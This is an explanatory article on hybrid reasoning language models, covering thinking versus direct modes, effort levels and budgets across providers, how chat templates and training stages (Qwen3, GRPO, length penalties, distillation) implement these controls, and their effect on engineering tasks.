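# Hybrid thinking modes in language models: reasoning first or answering directly on engineering tasks

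## What a hybrid reasoning model is

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can either work through a problem in writing before answering or answer directly. The written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or "trace" for short, and a response without one is called a direct answer. Both kinds of response come from the same weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model writes. The two settings are usually called thinking mode and non-thinking mode.

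Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the design widely known in February 2025, and most large developers have since sold some version of it. Engineers care about the setting because a trace takes time and money to produce but improves the answer on only some tasks.

### Tokens, traces and direct answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of it. A common English word is usually one token, while a variable name such as `per_page` may take two or three. To write a response, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one and appends it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the software picks a token that marks the end.

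Each token therefore depends on everything before it. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of a direct answer is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In thinking mode the model first generates a trace z from p(z | x), and then an answer from p(y | x, z). The weights are the same as in direct mode, but the answer also depends on the trace. The model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether it is a bracket or the decisive step of a proof, so generating a trace is a simple way to use more computation on a hard question. The trace can contain mistakes, and these influence the answer just as correct steps do.

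OpenAI says its models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. A sample usage record in Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* has 348 output tokens, with 312 in the trace and 36 in the visible answer.

### One bug report, two responses

Take a small Python function that works out how many pages a website needs to list its products:

```python
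def page_count(items, per_page):
    return len(items) // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. A user reports that with 20 products and 10 per page, the site shows three pages and the third is empty. A direct answer might read:

> Remove the `+ 1`, so that the line reads `return len(items) // per_page`.

In thinking mode the model might first write this trace:

> For 20 items, 20 // 10 + 1 gives 3 pages, but the expected result is 2. Dropping the + 1 fixes this case, but 25 // 10 is 2 and 25 items need 3 pages, so the last five products would disappear. The division has to round up. (25 + 9) // 10 is 3 and (20 + 9) // 10 is 2, as required. For an empty list, 9 // 10 is 0, where the old code gave 1. I should mention that change.

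And then the answer:

> Round up: `return (len(items) + per_page - 1) // per_page`. An empty list now gives 0 pages; it used to give 1.

The example exaggerates the difference, because rounding up this way is a familiar idiom and a current model would probably write the correct line in either mode. In the direct answer, nothing comes before the fix, so if the model considers the 25-item case at all, it has to do so while computing the first few tokens. With a trace, the result for 25 items is already in the text when the model starts on the fix.

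A programmer with a test for 25 products would have caught the bad fix anyway. Such a test is an external check, meaning it checks the answer without relying on the model's own judgement. How useful a trace is depends largely on whether such a check is available.

### From prompting to a switch

Reasoning before answering started as a prompting technique. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before a new question. With no change to the models themselves, this led large models to write out their own steps and do better on arithmetic and other multi-step problems.

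OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to teach its o1 model, released as a preview in September 2024, to produce a long reasoning trace before every answer. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, o1 solved 83% of the problems, compared with 13% for OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o. In OpenAI's tests, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation spent before answering, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which performed comparably to o1 at lower cost.

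OpenAI presented its reasoning model, o1, as a complement to GPT-4o, and DeepSeek built its own, R1, on its existing V3, which remained the model for quick answers. Anyone who wanted both reasoning and quick answers had to keep two separate models and choose one for each request.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined reasoning first and answering directly in one model. In *Think smart, not hard*, an article for IBM, Brodsky compared the control to a light switch and reported that Anthropic based the design on an analogy with people, who use the same brain for quick and slow answers. The analogy is not evidence that a merged model works better than two specialised ones. A stronger, practical argument in the article is that a business can pay for long reasoning only on the requests that need it. IBM gave its Granite models a similar toggle. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of hybrid models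 with downloadable weights, which let outside researchers run both modes and compare them.

### From a switch to a scale

OpenAI came to the same design from the opposite direction, starting with models that always reasoned. Its o3-mini, released in January 2025, offered low, medium and high effort levels, which are named settings that change how much work a model does on a request. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists two later additions. The setting "none" became available with GPT-5.1, and "xhigh", a step above high, became standard after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI offered six settings, from none to max, on both the flagship and smaller versions.

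Google first gave users a numeric control. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, they could set a thinking budget, which limits the tokens the model may spend on its trace. They could set it to zero, though Google Cloud warns that text resembling reasoning may still appear in the answer, which is usually called leakage. Users could not turn thinking off in the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) announced a named thinking level as the simpler control from Gemini 3 onwards. Anthropic also moved to named levels. According to *Reasoning*, a page on model settings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both companies have deprecated numeric budgets, and Claude models from 4.7 on no longer accept them.

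The steps on these scales are very uneven. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had OpenAI's newest models draw a pelican on a bicycle. With Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. This was a single, non-engineering prompt, but a nearly eightfold cost difference between two settings of one model is a reason to check which setting is in use.

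In late 2026 the leading developers offer rather different things:

| Model | Can the user turn the trace off? | Effort levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | UK AISI, Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | UK AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | UK AISI |
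| Gemini 4 Argon | Google lists no off value | low, medium, high | Google's *Gemini thinking* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | low, high, max | UK AISI |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes, and off is the default | high | UK AISI |

The top models from Anthropic and OpenAI no longer have a simple off switch for reasoning, which remains mostly in their lower-tier models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none" as a reasoning setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The pattern is less clear for Gemini, because UK AISI's testing software translates a request for no reasoning into a disabled setting on Gemini models outside the Pro line.

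"Always on" is a misleading description, however. Anthropic uses it for Claude Fable 5.1, and it also applies to Fable 5.2, but it means only that the user cannot forbid a reasoning trace. The model may still skip one. According to Anthropic, Claude assesses each request and may answer a simple factual question directly but reason more deeply about a tricky debugging task, and no effort level guarantees a trace. UK AISI found something similar with GPT-5.6, which sometimes used no reasoning tokens on easy prompts even at higher settings. These models are still hybrids because they give both kinds of response, but the choice is now largely made by the model instead of the user.

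A clean comparison of answers with and without a reasoning trace requires a model whose reasoning can be turned off completely, which often means an older or smaller one. On Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, an experimenter can only compare more effort with less, and effort affects more than the length of the trace. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says effort controls how much work the model does on the whole request, and suggests raising it when Claude has skipped a file, left the tests unrun or abandoned a change halfway. If a model solves more tasks at high effort, the cause may be longer reasoning or other extra work, such as opening more files.

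### Engineering tasks and agents

The engineering tasks covered here are writing and repairing code, reviewing code, diagnosing failures in running systems such as an unresponsive web service, and reasoning about physical devices. Most of the evidence comes from software, because a test suite can show within minutes whether a repair works, whereas a diagnosis of a worn bearing may go unconfirmed until somebody opens the machine.

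OpenAI recommends different effort levels for different engineering tasks: low for straightforward coding, medium or high for coding by agents, high for complex debugging, and xhigh for security and code review. It advises using xhigh only when the customer's own tests show a clear benefit. OpenAI gives no measurements with this guidance, and it earns more when customers use more tokens. Still, the guidance suggests that no single setting is right for all engineering work.

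Language models now do much of their engineering work as agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test, reads the result, and chooses the next call, until it stops. The harness is the software that runs this loop. It supplies the tools, carries out the calls and manages what the model sees of the work so far. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

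An agent chooses at every step whether to reason first or act directly. Anthropic notes that the model typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new instruction, and may do none in later requests that only process tool results, even at max effort. A single task can therefore easily contain both modes. The same model at the same effort level can also get different results in two harnesses, because one may run the tests automatically while the other leaves that to the model.

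### Measures and benchmarks

Four benchmarks appear often in research on coding models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers screened the issues for clear descriptions and fair tests, and the model has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has the same format, but its tasks are longer and often require changes to several files. In Terminal-Bench, an agent gets a command line and a task such as compiling a program or configuring a server, and scripts check the result. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so testers can select problems newer than a model's training data.

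The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions with a correct answer, which suits tasks like naming the cause of a fault. For code the usual measure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes the tests. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

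where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. With 3 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A benchmark score averages these estimates over all its tasks.

Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model with a pass@1 of 30% might solve three tenths of the tasks every time and the rest never, so its pass@5 would also be 30%. Another might have a 30% chance on each task, so its pass@5 would be about 83% if the attempts are independent.

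The basic measure of expense is the number of output tokens, including those in the reasoning trace. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for the trace at the output rate, even when the user never sees the full text. Accuracy alone is therefore an incomplete result, and developers have begun to advertise token efficiency as well. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

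In Anthropic's sample record, one response with a trace used slightly more output tokens than nine direct answers of 36 tokens each. Nine direct attempts might therefore work better than one with reasoning, if the model's failures vary from attempt to attempt and there is a way to identify an attempt that worked. A programmer can use a good test suite for this. An engineer who has to decide from a vibration reading whether to shut down a pump generally has no such check, so pass@1 is the measure that matters there.

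## How a request sets the amount of reasoning

A user can turn reasoning on or off, limit it to a number of tokens, or choose a named effort level. In models whose workings are public, software converts this setting into extra text in the prompt, a rule for cutting the reasoning short, or both. The model then continues the prompt as it would any other.

### From a switch to an empty trace

A conversation is a list of messages, but a model reads a single string of tokens. A small script called a chat template converts the list into that string, adding markers to show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. At the end, it adds a marker that opens the model's own turn, and the model starts generating there.

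Suppose a programmer sends the `page_count` bug report to Qwen3 with thinking on, which is the default. The model writes an opening marker, works through the 20-item and 25-item cases in its trace, writes a closing marker, and then gives the fix. If the programmer passes `enable_thinking=False`, the template inserts both markers, with nothing between them, at the start of the model's turn. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) prints this prefilled text and explains that Qwen3 learned in training to respond directly after the empty block. The first token the model generates is therefore part of the answer. In the notation p(y | x, z), turning thinking off makes the trace z empty without changing the weights.

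Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the markers mainly show where the trace begins and ends, so that software can separate it from the answer or hide it. The markers add no reasoning ability, and any other pair of strings would work as well.

Qwen3 also has a weaker switch. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a user can type `/no_think` or `/think` in a message. If a conversation contains several of these flags, the model follows the last one. Raschka calls the flag a soft switch and the prefilled block a hard one. The flag is weaker because the model has to follow an instruction and write the empty block itself, whereas the prefilled block ends the trace before the model generates anything. Even with the prefilled block, the model can still reason in the visible answer.

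Other developers use small variations. The template for Z.ai's GLM-5 starts the model's turn with an opening thinking marker when thinking is on and with only a closing marker when it is off. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also use an opening marker when thinking is on, but they use an empty thinking block when it is off.

Small differences in the prompt can change a model's answers. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of decisions about images, video and other inputs, compared a prompt with thinking off to a thinking-mode prompt with an empty reasoning trace. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models, but the thinking-mode prompt has an extra line that sets the effort for Qwen3.8-27B and an extra flag for Gemma 4. On image and video questions, models with such additions were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty-trace prompt, although neither prompt let them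 write a trace. An experimenter who wants direct answers should therefore use the model's own off setting, since a thinking budget of zero may produce a different prompt.

### Numeric budgets

An on/off switch leaves the length of the reasoning trace to the model, while a thinking budget limits it. Developers of open models have found two different ways to enforce a budget.

Software outside the model enforces Qwen3's thinking budget. When the trace reaches the user's limit, the software stops generation and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and that the solution has to come from the thinking so far. It then adds the closing marker, and the model writes an answer from the unfinished trace. In the `page_count` example, stopping just after the 20-item case would leave a trace that ends with the suggestion to drop the `+ 1`, without the 25-item case that shows this is a mistake.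 The Qwen team did not train the model for such interruptions and reports that the ability to answer from an incomplete trace emerged from training on both modes.

Some small models need a limit of this kind to be usable. In tests for the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes reasoned indefinitely without writing the closing marker. Their benchmark scores were close to zero without a limit. The testers used vLLM, a program for running language models, to end the reasoning after 32,000 tokens. They called that figure arbitrary because Qwen publishes no official limit for models of this size.

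ByteDance's Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter open model, instead writes a running count of its token budget into its reasoning trace. In a sample from ByteDance's instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the budget is 512 tokens. The trace includes notes that 129 tokens have been used and 383 remain, then 258 and 254, then 393 and 119. After a final note that the budget is exhausted, the answer begins. In principle, these notes let the model wrap up its reasoning as the limit approaches, whereas Qwen3 has no such signal. Each pair of numbers adds up to 512, so the subtraction is right, but the count of tokens used could still be wrong.

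According to FriendliAI's *Seed OSS 36B Instruct*, the model's reasoning trace has no length limit unless the user sets a budget. FriendliAI recommends budgets in multiples of 512 because ByteDance trained the model extensively on those values. With a budget of 0, the model answers directly, according to vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B Instruct*.

The numeric budgets in commercial services are looser. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which covers the older Claude models that still accept a budget, describes it as a target that the model may stop well short of. The minimum budget is 1,024 tokens. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the budget in Gemini 2.5 a soft limit. If a request doesn't set a budget, the model sets its own, up to 8,192 tokens.

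A budget also doesn't make a model stop once it has the answer. In Google Cloud's sample runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 1,024 tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, an equation many people could factor in their heads, and used between 885 and 908 tokens on the trace.

### Effort levels

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights whose effort level is set by a phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The phrase, such as "Reasoning: low", names one of three levels: low, medium or high. Higher levels produce longer traces on average. The phrase works because OpenAI trained the models to respond to it. The models also label each message with a channel: "analysis" for the trace, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer.

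The lowest effort level can nearly turn reasoning off. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 86 trace tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort on a test of social bias. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of those responses had no trace.

OpenAI has not published how the setting works in its closed models, though Raschka presumes they also receive it through the system prompt. Other open models use their own wording. DeepSeek V4's maximum setting adds an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Nemotron's medium setting appends a short note to the latest user message. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1, so a system message might specify an effort level of 0.8.

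According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting for Claude affects every token in a response, including tool calls, and works even when thinking is off. At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations in one call and skip the introduction. At high effort, it may explain a plan first, make more calls and write more comments in the code. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the setting also controls how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

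A programmer who asks for the `page_count` fix at low effort might therefore get only a corrected line. At high effort, Claude might also look for other functions that depend on the page count and run the tests. The visible reply may be about as long in both cases. Anthropic's general description of effort includes explanations and other text, but according to its notes on individual models, effort barely changes the length of replies from Fable 5.2 and does not reliably shorten those from Opus 5. Anthropic recommends asking for shorter replies in the prompt.

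Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget. Basu Mallick and Schmid likewise describe Gemini's thinking levels as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a number of tokens. OpenAI also offers pro mode, a second control that makes the model do more work at any given effort level, and it bills for all of that work.

A request that names no setting gets the model's default, and the defaults vary widely:

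| Model | Default setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Thinking on, high effort | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Thinking on, medium effort | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Thinking off, high effort | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1 | None | Microsoft |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Medium | Google Cloud |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Google Cloud |

Anthropic treats effort and thinking as separate settings, so Opus 4.8 can run at high effort without writing a reasoning trace. OpenAI changed its default reasoning effort from medium to none with GPT-5.1, so a company that relied on the default would have turned reasoning off if it moved to GPT-5.1 without changing its code.

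Changing the setting partway through a conversation can be expensive. Providers store their processing of the earlier text in a prompt cache and charge less when a new request reuses it. Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level changes the prompt. In its example, the second request reused 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third changed the effort from medium to low, and all 3,546 had to be processed again. With newer Claude models, attaching the effort change to a single message can avoid this.

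### Leaving the decision to the model

With a fixed budget, Claude writes a trace on every request. Newer Claude models decide whether to write one, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, and the effort level affects that decision. At low effort, Claude skips the trace for simple tasks. At medium effort it may skip the trace for simple queries, and at high effort it writes one for most requests that would benefit. Anthropic also says that Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer.

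Users can influence how much a model reasons by asking in plain language. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message that needs reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating." to one that does not. A harness could add the first sentence when an agent must plan and the second when it only confirms a routine step. Anthropic warns that the exact wording can matter, and that on Claude Haiku 5.5 the second sentence does not reliably reduce reasoning. It recommends setting the effort level first and using such sentences only if the result is still wrong.

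The other large providers also let the amount of reasoning vary under the same setting. OpenAI's models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks at a given effort level, and Google Cloud says Gemini may respond without a reasoning trace even when the user has set a level or a budget. Software built on these models therefore has to accept responses with and without a trace. A log of settings does not show which answers involved reasoning, so a team that needs this information has to record the number of reasoning tokens in each response.

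### Reasoning between tool calls

An agent learns most of what it needs from the files it opens and the tests it runs, and a trace written only at the start cannot take those results into account. Interleaved thinking lets the model write further traces between tool calls. For example, an agent fixing `page_count` might reason about the division, run the tests, see a failure for an empty list, and reason again before editing the line. Claude models with adaptive thinking do this automatically.

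Anthropic's *Thinking* defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the final reply, including any tool calls, and the whole turn runs in a single mode. If a harness changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the service turns thinking off for that request without reporting an error.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an unusual intermediate setting, "between_tools". It removes the reasoning trace at the start but keeps short notes between tool calls, in which the model reports what it has found and what it will do next. Anthropic distinguishes these notes from reasoning because the model writes them for the person watching the agent.

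Within a turn, earlier traces have to stay in the context (the text the model can read as it generates), or the model would lose the reasoning behind its own tool calls. The harness therefore has to send the traces back with each tool result. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning, so the harness returns an encrypted copy that it cannot read.

Developers disagree more about whether to keep reasoning traces from past turns when the user sends a new message. OpenAI says to remove them for gpt-oss. Its commercial models before GPT-5.6 also left them out by default, but the GPT-5.6 models keep them. Anthropic keeps them for Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, and Haiku 5.5, and drops them for older models.

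One of OpenAI's code samples shows why keeping reasoning traces between turns matters for engineering. The user first asks the model to inspect a repository and identify the likely bug, then asks it to patch the bug. If the trace from the first turn is still in the context, the model can see which explanations it considered and rejected. Otherwise, it has only the visible answer and the record of its tool calls. But old traces fill the context and count as input on every later request, and any mistaken diagnosis in them stays there too. Anthropic says that keeping traces does not make the model perform worse, but gives no measurements.

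Reasoning traces may also disappear when a user changes models. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within one family, such as GPT-5.6. A conversation loses its earlier reasoning when it moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, but on Anthropic's own service it keeps that reasoning when it moves the other way.

### When the trace leaves no room for the answer

Most services let the user cap the length of a response, and the cap usually covers the trace and the answer together. If the trace uses most or all of it, the user gets a partial answer or none, and still pays. One of OpenAI's code samples sets a limit of 300 tokens on a request for a short script, and includes a branch for when the model reaches the limit during reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. For agentic coding with Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends setting the cap to the model's maximum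 of 128,000.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much damage a tight limit can do. They gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, once in each mode, with the same limit on total output:

| Output limit | Direct answers correct | Correct with thinking on | Thinking responses that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
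| 512 tokens | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

The loss comes almost entirely from responses that ran out of room. If F(b) is the share of thinking responses that finish within b tokens, then

accuracy(b) = F(b) · (accuracy when finished) + (1 − F(b)) · (accuracy when cut off)

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the rest, 31.8% were correct, so overall accuracy was 56.9%. The 99.0% is probably inflated, because problems with responses that finish early are likely to be easier. The gap between direct mode and thinking was wider with larger models. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% in direct mode and 18.4% with thinking on, because its traces were longer and only 0.7% of them finished.

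These results provide little evidence about the value of reasoning when the token limit is high enough. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's thinking mode caught up with direct mode at a limit of 2,048 tokens, though it used an average of 744 tokens compared with 153 for direct mode. The experiment also cut responses off at the limit, even mid-sentence, and searched the truncated text for a number, without the closing step that Qwen3's own thinking budget provides. Truncation might affect code more than arithmetic, since an incomplete patch is usually useless.

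One remedy is to give the trace and the answer separate limits. Nie and colleagues stopped the trace at its limit and passed it, finished or not, to a second request in non-thinking mode. With a 4,096-token limit on reasoning, this raised accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 71.0% to 74.0%. Their system tried a direct answer first and reasoned only when that attempt reached its token limit, so the separate limits may not explain the whole gain.

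When the limit truncates answers, Anthropic suggests raising it if the answers needed the reasoning and lowering the effort setting if they did not. In an agent, the limit applies to each request, so it does not cap the cost of the whole task.

### The same name for different amounts

Each developer defines its own effort levels, so the same name can mean different things on different models. "High" is the top setting on Gemini 4 Argon and the third of five on Claude Fable 5.2. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) lists two settings for GLM 5.2, and "high" is the lower one. *Medmarks* (2026) notes that "medium" is the default for gpt-oss. It is also the default for Claude Opus 5.5, but the two models may not do similar amounts of work at that setting.

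The same level name can mean different amounts of reasoning, even within one product line. Anthropic says that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and that Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. It advises customers who change models to retest the levels on their own tasks. Anyone comparing two models at "high" should therefore also compare how many tokens each one used.

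## How one model is trained for both modes

Developers teach both modes in post-training, the phase that turns a model trained to continue general text into one that answers requests. They mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

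### Qwen3's four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how Alibaba trained its two flagship models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, in four stages. In the first two stages the model learns to reason, and in the last two it also learns to answer directly.

Stage 1 is supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. The problems come from mathematics, code, logic and science, and each has a verified answer or a set of test cases. The Qwen team used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove problems whose answers are hard to check and those the model could solve without reasoning. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. The team threw out solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing or a trace that disagreed with the final answer. They kept this stage short so that the model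 would learn the basic patterns of reasoning and still have room to improve in the next stage.

Stage 2 is reinforcement learning on 3,995 new problems, each with an automatic checker. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to the same problem and compares them with each other. Response i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

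Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore chose problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the larger model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

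A reward for correct answers can be enough to teach reasoning. Raschka points out that DeepSeek did not score the reasoning traces when it trained R1, yet the model learned to backtrack and correct its mistakes.

Stage 3, thinking mode fusion, adds direct answers through supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. For the thinking examples, the stage 2 model answered the stage 1 problems again, and the team kept the good responses. This lets the model practise what it can already do, which is meant to protect its reasoning. The direct examples cover coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other everyday requests. Each has the `/no_think` flag in the request and, before the answer, an empty thinking block, which is later used to turn thinking off. Some thinking examples have no flag, so the model learns to think by default.

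Stage 4 is reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, calling tools and obeying the mode flags. Programs score the responses that rules can check, and other models score the rest.

The Qwen team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Test | Thinking, after stage 2 | Thinking, after stage 3 | Thinking, after stage 4 | Direct, after stage 3 | Direct, after stage 4 |
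|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Tool use (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

Switching modes within a conversation mostly worked after fusion (stage 3), and reinforcement learning (stage 4) made it reliable. On a separate test of this ability, the model's score rose from 88.7 after stage 3 to 98.9 after stage 4.

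The last two stages lowered the model's thinking-mode scores by 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 on AIME. The team accepted this to get a more versatile model, and suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened its specialised skills. The figures cannot confirm that, because stage 3 added direct answers and new kinds of task at the same time. The trade still looks good for engineering work, since an agent that calls tools often probably benefits more from 22 extra points on tool use than it loses from slightly worse results on contest problems.

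Alibaba taught its smaller models both modes almost entirely through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", instead of repeating all four stages. The student first learned to imitate the teacher's responses in both modes. It then wrote its own responses in either mode, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. In a comparison on mathematics and code with the 8-billion-parameter model, this second step took 1,800 GPU hours and gave a LiveCodeBench score of 60.3. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU hours and gave a score of 52.9.

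Alibaba also went back to separate models for a time. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later release, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has no mode switch. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes separate training data for the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model that reads images. The newer Qwen3.5 models have both modes again.

### Putting a price on length

Qwen3 learns during training to either write a trace or answer without one. A model with effort levels must also learn to write shorter or longer traces for the same problem. Raschka describes two ways to teach this. Developers can fine-tune the model on examples that pair "low" with short traces and "high" with long ones, or they can put the level in the prompt during reinforcement learning and penalise length more heavily at the lower levels.

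A simple reward of the second kind is

R = C − λL

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the trace, and λ is a price per token. Each effort level has its own λ.

Suppose that on some debugging task a 10,000-token trace leads to a correct fix 85% of the time, and a 2,000-token trace 70% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.85 − 10,000λ and 0.70 − 2,000λ. The longer trace is better only if 0.15 is more than 8,000λ, so λ has to be below about 0.000019. Two values on either side of that limit give opposite results:

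| Level | λ | Expected reward, 2,000 tokens | Expected reward, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.00005 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.000005 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Writing 1,000 more tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1,000λ, which is five percentage points at the low level here and half a point at the high level. On an easy task that the model gets right at either length, the short trace scores higher at both levels.

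This is a simplification, since a real model can generate countless possible traces, not just two fixed lengths, and neither DeepSeek nor Thinking Machines Lab has published its exact formula. The reward exists only during training. When a user later selects "high", the model follows patterns it learned to associate with that label and doesn't calculate anything with λ.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of λ. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through λL. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes λ, so the shortest response gets the same advantage whether λ is large or tiny. On easy problems, training for high effort would therefore push towards short traces as strongly as training for low effort. A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division, or by setting a token limit instead of a length penalty.

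### The disclosed recipes

Published recipes for effort levels differ in how they control length and how they combine the levels in one model. The details about DeepSeek come from its own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and most of the other details here come from Raschka's comparison of open models.

| Model | Settings | How training controls length | How the settings get into one model |
|---|---|---|---|
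| gpt-oss | low, medium, high | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4 | non-think, high, max | A different length penalty and context window for each mode | Distillation from specialist models |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | A reward of −1 for exceeding a token budget | Distillation from nine specialist models |
| Inkling | Any value from 0 to 1 | A cost per token that depends on the effort value | Reinforcement learning of one model across the range |
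| Nemotron 3 Ultra | off, medium, regular | Examples of medium-effort traces, then length-adjusted rewards | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of one model |

For gpt-oss, Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined fine-tuning examples with length-dependent rewards.

DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The length penalty and context window depended on the mode, with a smaller penalty and a longer window for max than for high. In DeepSeek's reasoning and knowledge tests, the context windows for the three modes were 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens.

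The company then combined more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, the same idea as the second step for Qwen3's small models. The student writes a response, and training compares its probabilities for each token with those of the specialists. The quantity to minimise is

Loss = w₁ · D(student ‖ teacher₁) + w₂ · D(student ‖ teacher₂) + …

where each w is a teacher's weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. DeepSeek says the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task, for example the coding specialist on a programming problem, and that this largely avoids the losses that come from averaging the weights of several models or mixing all tasks in one round of reinforcement learning. Raschka notes that the account does not make clear how the effort modes and subject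 areas were divided among the teachers.

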